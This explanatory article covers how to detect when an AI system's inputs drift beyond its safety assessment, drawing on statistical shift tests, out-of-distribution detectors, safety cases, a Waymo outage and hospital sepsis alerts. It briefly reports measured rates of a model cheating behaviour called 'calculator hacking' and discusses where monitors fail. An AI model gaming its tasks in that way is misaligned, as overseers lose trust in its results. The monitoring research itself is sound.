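# Detecting when an AI system's inputs drift outside what its safety assessment covered

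## What a safety assessment covers and how inputs can leave it

A safety assessment is the set of tests and arguments a developer or regulator uses to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy. The tests run before release on selected inputs, such as prompts for a chatbot, road scenes for a driverless car, or patient records for a hospital model. After release, the inputs come from whoever uses the system, and the mix changes. This change, measured against an earlier or assumed mix of inputs, is called drift or distribution shift. Drift matters for safety because an assessment supports much weaker conclusions about inputs unlike those it covered.

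### What the tests sample

A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model. To measure how often the model helps with requests it should decline, Anthropic sent it harmful prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy, in English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, French, Russian and Korean. For longer conversations, the company's policy experts described invented users, each with a persona, an aim and some tactics, and another Claude model played the user. The test suite on covert influence campaigns has ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios.

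That is a fairly careful sample. The same harmful request made in Swahili falls outside it, and Anthropic notes that the quality of the model's output varies by language. A line of persuasion that the policy experts did not think of also falls outside it.

A model's failure rate also depends on the setting, so it means little without saying where the prompts come from. When Anthropic tested the bare model through its API, the interface by which other companies' software uses the model, 94.67% of responses to single harmful prompts were harmless. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, the same model scored 99.53%. The difference was the system prompt, a block of instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. The failure rate was 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, a factor of about eleven. Neither figure predicts the rate of harm in real use, because Anthropic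 graded strictly and ran the tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

OpenAI built the main safety benchmark in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet responded well. This method makes sense because dangerous requests are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any. However, the system card warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic, so they do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

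Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour in deployment, and lists what the inference needs. There must be enough trials to separate signal from noise. The test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment. And passing must reflect some real property of the model, as opposed to its having learned to pass. Drift attacks the second condition, but the arithmetic of the first is worth a look, because it shows how little slack there is to begin with. Suppose a model gets through *n* prompts without a single harmful response, and the question is whether its true harm rate is the worrying *p*ᵤ or the acceptable *p*ₛ. The clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the worrying rate by

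[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

If the two candidate harm rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability for the higher one from 50% to about 44%. The method works well for more common harms. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds of the higher rate. Kaur also insists that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. It also depends on factors such as how the prompts were sampled, so a change in who sends which prompts can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

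One remedy is to take the test inputs from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the misbehaviour. The resulting sample is much closer to real use, but for most of the work it excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, everything sent through the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, any conversation with a file attached, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. About 1.3 million conversations remained. Even a sample that large provides no direct evidence about excluded uses, such as a law firm uploading contracts.

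### Writing the limits down

Safety engineers use a standard document, the safety case, to state what an assessment claims and where the claim stops applying. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case has objectives (for instance, a ceiling on the yearly probability of a disaster), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in fixed design rules. The older engineering definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment".

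Drift threatens the scope of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to specify the system, its intended deployment and the later changes the argument already allows for, and to list assumptions, expiry dates and excluded uses such as medical diagnosis. This is demanding but possible for a nuclear plant, whereas the scope for a general-purpose chatbot tends to grow until it excludes almost nothing. In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, anyone with a free online account can use the model. They concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario for such a system one by one, and suggest that developers may have to write narrower cases for particular applications. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. An open-ended scope surely makes that problem worse.

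Makers of driverless cars write down their systems' limits in more detail, in an operational design domain (ODD). The ODD lists the conditions under which a system is designed and claimed to work safely, such as road types, geographical area, speed range, weather and time of day. Safety claims apply only within those conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) calls the ODD a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks and proposes a way to derive it from recorded data.

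An input can fall inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it. But if only a few training images contained the rare sign, the car may never have learned it, because the engineers included it in the ODD without covering it adequately in training. A monitor that checks only the ODD's written conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether the road is on the map, would report no problem.

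*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for general models that handle text, images and other media, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. It observes that existing ODDs have been limited to attributes specific to vehicles. The case for extending them is strong in principle because, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, a claim is incomplete unless it includes its domain. In practice this is difficult because there is no agreed list of variables for conversations, whereas rain and speed can be measured. Chatbots may also answer requests outside their assigned purpose, and *OffTopicEval* (2025) found every model it tested far from reliable at refusing them. Newer models may do better, but a company that writes "billing questions only" into its assessment should not assume that its chatbot will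 answer only billing questions.

### How inputs change

Statisticians classify the changes by which probability distribution they affect. For an input *x* and its correct answer *y*, *p*(*x*) describes how often each input occurs, *p*(*y*) how often each answer is correct, and *p*(*y*|*x*) how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian.

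In label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x*|*y*), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. For example, a phrase might occur in 10% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. When spam makes up 20% of all mail, a message with the phrase is spam 71% of the time. If spam rises to 50% of mail and each kind of message is written as before, that figure becomes 91%, so a spam filter tuned to the old proportions is too lenient. The phrase also appears in 5.5% of all mail, up from 2.8%, so a monitor that looks only at inputs could detect a change.

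Monitoring inputs alone cannot detect concept shift, in which *p*(*y*|*x*) changes and *p*(*x*) does not. Suppose a moderation model has learned that a slang word is harmless, and people begin to use it as the name of a drug, in about as many messages as before and with much the same phrasing. The correct verdict on these messages has changed even though they look the same as before.

Real changes often mix the types. A hospital robot that switches from working with staff to working with patients receives different inputs and also needs to respond differently to some of the inputs it received before.

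These definitions come from systems that choose among a fixed set of answers, and they fit a general-purpose model only loosely. For such a model it is more useful to divide the traffic into kinds of input. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the traffic and the system fails on a fraction *r*ₖ of it, the overall failure rate is

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

An assessment can then go wrong in two ways. The first is that a new kind of input appears that the tests didn't include, so nobody has measured its failure rate. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the expansion of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, to 15 American cities keeps exposing its cars to situations for which they have no scripted response.

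The other possibility is that a familiar kind of input becomes much more common. Based on Anthropic's two figures, the failure rate on the test prompts would be about 1% if 10% of harmful requests reached the model through the bare API and 90% through claude.ai. If the split moved to half and half, the rate would be 2.9%, about three times as high, even though Anthropic had tested every kind of request involved and the model had not changed.

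This second kind of change looks easier to handle than the first, since one can put the new shares into the formula and recompute. That works only if the failure rates stay fixed when the shares change.

### The San Francisco power cut

They changed on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a failure in the utility PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major roads. The following account comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later.

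Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests a confirmation check before proceeding, a precaution Waymo introduced early in its deployment. This had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some responses came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began a software update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

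The company has an interest in the milder telling. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams, where Waymo writes of delays contributing to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. On the mechanism, though, there is no reason to doubt it, and it is simple enough to reproduce with invented numbers. Say that remote staff can answer 60 requests an hour and that a car asks at one dark light in twenty. If the fleet meets 400 dark lights an hour, that makes 20 requests, and the staff have time to spare. If it meets 2,000, there are 100 requests, and the queue grows by 40 every hour for as long as the outage lasts. No car has become any worse at reading a dark light. The cars share one pool of helpers, and past a certain volume the wait at each light depends on how many other cars are asking.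 (Waymo gave no figures for its requests or its staff.)

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a physical form of the same coupling. Some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and an operator that treats each car as independent has difficulty clearing such a jam.

The case also shows the limit of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores each input separately by how much it differs from the reference inputs. Each dark light that Saturday resembled dark lights the cars had dealt with before, so such a detector probably would not have flagged any of them. The change would have been visible only in a count of dark lights across the fleet.

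### Three questions about a change

It helps to separate three questions in an episode like this one: whether the inputs have changed, whether the change undermines a safety claim, and what should be done about it.

In San Francisco, a count of dark signals would have answered the first question within minutes. The second takes more thought. The claim that a car can cross a junction with a dark light held up, but the underlying assumption that somebody would answer in time when the car asked did not. On the third question, Waymo paused service and later changed its software. Regulators have other remedies, including restrictions that in effect shrink the ODD. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that in November 2026 California ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", after what Waymo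 called recent encounters with freeway construction zones.

Drift is harmful when it makes a system less safe or less accurate, and much of it does not. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of drift for one slice of ChatGPT traffic. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, under the same simulated conditions, so that only the users' side of the traffic differed. They conclude that if the simulation had been perfect in every other respect, the largest error in their forecasts across 20 kinds of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Their largest actual error was much bigger. A form of cheating they call calculator hacking occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, when they had predicted 1.7. Most of that gap came from differences between the simulation and the live product, and less of it from changes in users'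 conversations. These results are modestly reassuring, but they cover only neighbouring releases a few months apart and exclude business and API customers, whose uses might change in quite different ways.

Monitors that answer the first question can raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm), raise none when something has (a missed detection), or raise one late. The false alarm rate is how often the first happens, and the detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. Improving one of the three tends to worsen another. A monitor that runs once a day with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Running it separately on each of 16 policy areas raises that to 292, at which point people stop reading them. A stricter threshold reduces the number but misses more small changes. Larger batches of data make small changes easier to detect but take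 longer to fill, and a weekly tally would have come too late to help anyone in San Francisco that Saturday. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers set targets in advance, as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". All of these figures also depend on the reference distribution, the set of inputs the monitor compares live ones against, and choosing that set is a separate problem.

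Tracking how often a deployed system is wrong requires true labels, the correct answers to live inputs, and these are usually missing. A diagnosis may take weeks to confirm, and a bank that turns down a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Experts could label a sample, at a cost, if privacy terms allow them to read it, but many chatbot requests have no single correct answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, list the lack of a stable ground truth among the features that set AI apart from older engineering. They report that assessors instead compare the system with the person or program that did the job before, which often had no formal certification either, or use proxies such as expert consensus. OpenAI's proxy was another language model acting as grader, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge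 that its verdicts may be imperfect. Inputs arrive with every request and need no grading, which is why many monitors track *p*(*x*) alone, even though this misses concept shift.

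## The 2019 "Failing Loudly" experiments: statistical tests for a shifted input stream

A monitor that sees only inputs must decide whether a batch of live inputs comes from the same distribution as a batch of reference inputs. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Good tests have existed for decades for single numbers, such as waiting times. Images and text are harder, since even a small picture consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), presented at a conference in 2019, compared ways around this difficulty. Its title is a response to the complaint that a machine learning classifier, given an input unlike anything in its training data, usually returns an answer as normal and raises no error.

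The "Failing Loudly" experiments reduced each input to a few numbers and ran the statistical test on those. The open-source Python package Alibi Detect now provides tests of this kind, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) used it on malware classifiers.

### The set-up

Most of the experiments used two image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 grey values. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, each stored as 3,072 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues kept part of each collection as the reference and altered another part to simulate live inputs.

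Some alterations changed the images themselves, by adding random noise, by rotating, shifting and zooming, or by making tiny changes computed to fool a classifier. The "knock-out" alteration removed some images from one class and left the rest intact, so only the mix of classes changed. The most extreme alteration kept a single class and distorted some of its images. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned, and the batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

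For the shrinking step, the study tried these options:

- leaving the raw pixels alone;
- principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, and keeps 32 of them;
- a random projection to 32 numbers;
- an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes an image into 32 numbers, in a trained and an untrained version;
- a label classifier, meaning a network trained on the reference data to name the class, from which they took either the ten class probabilities or just the winning class;
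- a domain classifier, a network trained on half of the pooled images to tell reference from live. If it beats a coin toss on the other half, the batches differ.

### Two tests, worked by hand

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two batches of single numbers. Let *F*ₚ(*z*) be the share of reference values at or below *z*, and *F*_q(*z*) the same share for live values. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

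*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*ₚ(*z*) − *F*_q(*z*)|

Suppose a classifier gives five reference images a "cat" probability of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and five live images 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. At *z* = 0.4, four of the five reference values are at or below *z* but only one live value is, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Two batches of five from the same distribution produce a gap at least this large 36% of the time. With 50 values in each batch, a gap of 0.6 would occur by chance about once in 100 million tries. As a rule of thumb, a gap is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.36 × √(2/*n*), where *n* is the size of each batch. This threshold is 0.19 for batches of 100 inputs, 0.061 for 1,000 and 0.019 for 10,000.

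Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many numbers per input at once. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Rabanser and colleagues used *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with σ set to the median distance in the pooled data. For reference inputs *x* and live inputs *y*,

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

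where *x*′ and *y*′ are other members of the same batch. If both batches come from one distribution, inputs resemble the other batch as much as their own and the terms roughly cancel.

Take the reference values 0 and 1 and the live values 2 and 4. The median distance is 2. Similarity is 0.607 within the reference batch, 0.135 within the live batch, and 0.188 on average across the batches, so MMD² = 0.607 + 0.135 − 0.377 = 0.365. To judge that figure, the test shuffles the pooled values into new pairs and recomputes MMD². Four values split into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two give 0.163 and −0.528. The observed split gives the highest value, but that would happen one time in three even without a shift, so the result doesn't establish one. Larger batches can give a conclusive result, but they take more computation because MMD compares every pair of inputs. Two batches of 1,000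 make about 2 million pairs, and two of 10,000 make 200 million. The study ran MMD on batches of at most 1,000.

MMD can in principle detect changes that separate KS tests cannot. For example, half of a chatbot's prompts might be in French and half might concern medicine, with no link between the two. If all the French prompts become medical and all the others become non-medical, both shares stay at one half, so only a test that examines language and topic together can detect the change.

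### The Bonferroni correction

Running a KS test on each of a classifier's ten probabilities creates ten chances of a false alarm. If each test had a 5% false alarm rate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, so each test is run at 0.5%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5% even if the tests aren't independent, because that chance is never more than the sum of the tests' separate false alarm rates.

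Correcting for multiple tests lowers sensitivity, and the loss grows with the number of tests. On raw MNIST pixels, the significance threshold falls to about 0.00006. Rabanser and colleagues expected this to hurt detection and were surprised that the separate tests did about as well as MMD.

### What the tests detected

The best combination overall was a set of KS tests on the label classifier's ten probabilities. The figures below show how often it raised an alarm, averaged over the kinds of alteration.

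| Share of inputs altered | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 24% | 25% | 44% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% | 53% | 68% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 61% | 64% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues count a detection rate as better than chance only if it is above 50%. That is a harsh standard, since a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise an alarm only 5% of the time if it had no useful information. Even so, when only a tenth of the inputs have changed, a test on a batch of 1,000 misses the change nearly half the time.

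The averages combine kinds of alteration with very different detection rates. When only one class remained, 20 images were enough to detect the shift in every run. Heavy noise was detected in 63% of runs with 100 images and in all runs with 10,000. The lightest noise was never detected in more than 10% of runs. The knock-out, which is probably the closest of these to ordinary drift in a chatbot's traffic, was detected in 7% of runs with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Each figure seems to be based on 30 runs (two collections, three shares, five random splits), so a difference of a few points means little.

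The choice of representation also mattered. With 100 images, KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected 47% of the shifts, against 36% for raw pixels. Tests on the predicted class alone detected 22%, and the domain classifier detected 21%, though it reached 67% with 10,000 images. MMD worked best on the untrained autoencoder's output, detecting 43% of the shifts with 100 images and 61% with 1,000.

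The tests can also detect a real shift that does not harm the classifier. They detected one between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which were supposedly split at random. The shift came from the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training set. A KS test on the sixes gave a *p*-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier. In another experiment, the reference images showed household objects from one range of angles and the live images showed them from the opposite side. The tests detected this shift too, although it did not harm the classifier either.

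To tell such cases from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues used the domain classifier to select the inputs it most confidently assigned to the live batch, obtained correct labels for them, and measured the label classifier's accuracy on them. The method still requires someone who can supply correct labels, though in these experiments it needed them for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the inputs.

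### Why a classifier's own outputs work

There is a theorem behind the winning method, from earlier work by Lipton and others on label shift. Take a classifier that labels 90% of cats as cats and mislabels 20% of dogs as cats. If cats make up a share *s* of the images, the share of "cat" predictions is

0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.7*s*

The classifier labels 55% of images "cat" at *s* = 0.5 and 76% at *s* = 0.8. Every change in the true mix changes the mix of predictions, so a test on the predictions can replace a test on the images, even though the classifier makes mistakes. This fails only if the classifier labels cats and dogs "cat" equally often, because *s* then drops out of the formula. With more classes, the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each label, must have an inverse.

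The theorem assumes that images within each class stay the same. Noise and rotation violate that assumption, but the method still detected many of those shifts. One likely reason is that distorted images lower a classifier's confidence, so its probabilities change before its predicted class does. That would fit the poor results from testing the predicted class alone. Another is that the correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by only 10 for the classifier's outputs, but by 784 or 3,072 for raw pixels.

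The test cannot recover information that the shrinking step discards. Rabanser and colleagues concede that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the reduced numbers unchanged, and they do not offer the method as a defence against attackers. A chatbot also has no fixed list of classes, so its operator must run the tests on something else, such as an embedding (a list of numbers from a language model that represents the meaning of a text) or the scores of a safety classifier.

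### Testing the same stream every day

The experiments tested each batch once, but a deployed monitor repeats the test for as long as the product runs. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each repeat, just as it does when testing ten outputs. A daily test at a 5% significance level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks and a 79% chance within 30 days.

A Bonferroni correction can limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. To keep that chance at 5% for a whole year, each daily test must use a significance level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. With 1,000 inputs in each batch, this raises the smallest KS gap that triggers an alarm from 0.061 to 0.098. To hold it at 0.061, the operator would need about 2.6 times as many inputs a day. A busy service can supply that many, but the method requires an end date and tests each day separately, so a small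 drift that persists for weeks may never trigger an alarm.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends tools from industrial quality control instead. The monitor computes a statistic *W*ₜ from everything up to time *t* and raises an alarm at

τ = the first *t* at which *W*ₜ > *b*

with *b* set so that false alarms are rare while nothing has changed. A classic choice for *W*ₜ is a running total. Say 10% of prompts are normally in French, and each day the monitor adds the excess over 11%, resetting to zero whenever the total turns negative. If the share settles at 12%, the total grows by one point a day and passes a limit of five on the sixth day.

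Xie also warns against assuming that inputs are independent. Users react to earlier answers, and one conversation can produce many similar prompts. If 10,000 prompts came from 1,000 conversations with ten near-identical messages each, they would carry little more information than 1,000 prompts, and the proper KS threshold would be nearer 0.061 than 0.019. A monitor that used the lower threshold would constantly raise false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left this problem for future work.

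### Scoring one input at a time

OOD detection dispenses with batches. Three scores for single inputs recur in the literature, all of them taken from a trained classifier.

Maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, max over *k* of *p*(*y* = *k*|*x*). A low value marks the input as unfamiliar.

The energy score uses the logits *f*ₖ(*x*), the raw outputs that the classifier converts into probabilities:

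*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*))

High energy indicates an unfamiliar input. Logits of 8, 1 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.999 and an energy of −8. Logits of 2, −5 and −6 give the same maximum probability, because it depends only on the differences between logits, but their energy is −2. The higher energy reflects the classifier's much weaker activation on the second input.

Mahalanobis distance works on the features *e*(*x*), the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. With μ_c as the average features of class *c* and Σ as the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together,

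*D*²(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

This is the distance to the nearest class, measured in standard deviations. A displacement of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, and as 6 in a direction where it is 0.5.

Batch tests and single-input scores miss different kinds of shift. When Rabanser and colleagues reduced the live images to a single class, the undistorted images were ordinary, so scoring each one separately would not have flagged them. The batch test detected the change within 20 images. A similar problem arises in practice when people try to copy a language model by sending it many queries and training their own model on the answers. Each query is plausible by itself, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies MMD to a whole window of traffic.

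If five chat transcripts turn up among 10,000 news articles sent to a summarising model, they can move the KS gap by at most 0.0005. That is far below the threshold of 0.019, so a batch test can't detect them, but a score for each input can. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested this on a summariser trained on BBC articles. They averaged the model's internal vectors over each text and measured the Mahalanobis distance. The threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles accepted only 0.17% of chat dialogues. Rabanser and colleagues had suggested outlier detection for shifts that affect few inputs.

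But this threshold also flags 5% of ordinary articles, so the operator would find the five transcripts among about 500 flagged inputs. In *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu treat this as another multiple-testing problem and propose a rule that limits the expected proportion of flags that are false.

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, combine the two approaches by estimating from the flags how much of the stream has shifted. If a detector flags a fraction *t* of all inputs, catches a fraction *a* of the shifted ones and wrongly flags a fraction *b* of the rest, the estimated share of shifted inputs is

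(*t* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

They use this to predict a vision model's accuracy without labels, and their estimates are typically off by between 1 and 10 percentage points.

The formula requires a value for *a*, which depends on what the new inputs are. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, the same Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every chat dialogue but only 8% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. If it began to flag 6% of the stream instead of 5%, that could mean that 1% of inputs were now dialogues or that 35% were CNN and Daily Mail articles.

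News from an unfamiliar publisher can cause failures too. Hofmann and colleagues cite a known case in which a model trained on BBC articles "summarised" CNN stories as "All images are copyrighted". They attribute much of the detector's weakness to averaging the word vectors, because different texts can have the same average. For example, a text with word vectors at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average as one with (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their own method weights the vectors before combining them, and fails to flag 13% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 92% for plain Mahalanobis distance. The gain was small on an English–French translation model, where their method failed to flag 70% of unfamiliar texts on average, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

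### Do these scores answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores of this kind will not solve the problem. Maximum probability and energy measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to assign, while Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features are from those seen in training. None of these scores measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and a classifier trained only on familiar classes had no reason to learn what is needed to tell.

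A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks distinguished them with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, their features almost completely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 on this test. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. Uncertainty scores also err in the other direction, because a photograph containing several objects makes a classifier uncertain even when it comes from the familiar data. Across 14 image models, uncertainty scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

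The scores did worse in their text example. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar data. On two other collections of sentence pairs, over 95% of the unfamiliar inputs in one and over 92% in the other passed as familiar. Random guessing would have let through 95%, so the scores were almost useless as detectors. One of the collections poses the same task, however, so the model may have handled some of those inputs well.

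The usual remedies did little better. Increasing model size brought slow improvement. Training a model to be unsure on a sample of outliers reduced its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by over 10%, which is not worthwhile if the operator would rather the system handle such images. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the outliers in training resembled those that came later. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

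The criticism applies less to tests on batches, even those that use the same classifier. If dogs made up a fifth of the images and the classifier called them all cats, the share of "cat" predictions would rise from 33% to 47%, and a test on a few hundred images would detect the change. If the dogs had replaced the cats one for one, neither approach would have detected anything. The domain classifier in *Failing Loudly* does estimate the probability that Li and colleagues ask for, since it learns from live inputs what sets them apart. But it can do so only after a large batch of them has arrived, since its detection rate with 100 images was only 21%.

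Balachandran's *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply, though he calls his findings complementary. He had measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a set of scanned documents. He traced this to a fault in the benchmark: memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, had been in the training data, so the detector was right to rate them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Some published failures may therefore be artefacts. But across 19 clean settings, he still found the gap that Li and colleagues describe. A classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class could nearly always identify it from the model's responses, and no detector without such examples matched it.

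Other recent results mostly support the critics. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), an image benchmark, every conventionally trained classifier tested accepted most of the unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold. The best unsupervised detector in *MOOD* (2026), which tested models that predict the properties of materials, averaged an AUROC of 0.531, while scores above 0.85 are common on the older image benchmarks. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the best detector changes with both the subject matter and the model, so an operator cannot simply adopt the detector that won a published comparison.

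Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest opposing evidence for language models in *Trust The Typical*. They converted about 40,000 harmless prompts to embeddings and flagged new prompts that fell outside the neighbourhoods these embeddings formed. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one benchmark, their method wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, while most of the older OOD scores they adapted wrongly flagged over 90%. Two of the method's four measurements also use the other prompts in the batch, so it is partly a test on sets of prompts.

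These figures probably overstate how well it works. The harmless prompts were instructions to an assistant and the offensive texts came from separate collections, so a detector could score well by recognising which collection a text came from. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes the gains from one way of tuning OOD detectors to this kind of recognition. On HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests to an assistant, catching 95% of those requests meant flagging at least 58% of harmless prompts. A dangerous request in ordinary language is not statistically unusual, so a detector of unusual inputs has little basis for flagging it.

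## Hospital AI during COVID-19: a known shift and a model switched off

In the spring of 2020, the patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, people with milder illnesses stayed away, and patients with a new viral disease filled many of the beds. Models that scored hospital patients were scoring a different population from the one their developers had studied. Hospitals knew when and why the shift happened, so their response is a fair test of how quickly they can notice its effect on a model and act on it.

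### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, so many hospitals use software to scan patient records for signs of it. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, scores each patient and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted these alerts in four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to late April 2020. They used the same threshold everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned each hospital's counts to the date of its first COVID-19 case.

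| Week relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 1 week before | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
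| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

Part of that rise came from having fewer patients in the hospitals. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the others would still have produced 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14.4%. The missing patients therefore account for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than before, or at least were scored as sicker by the model.

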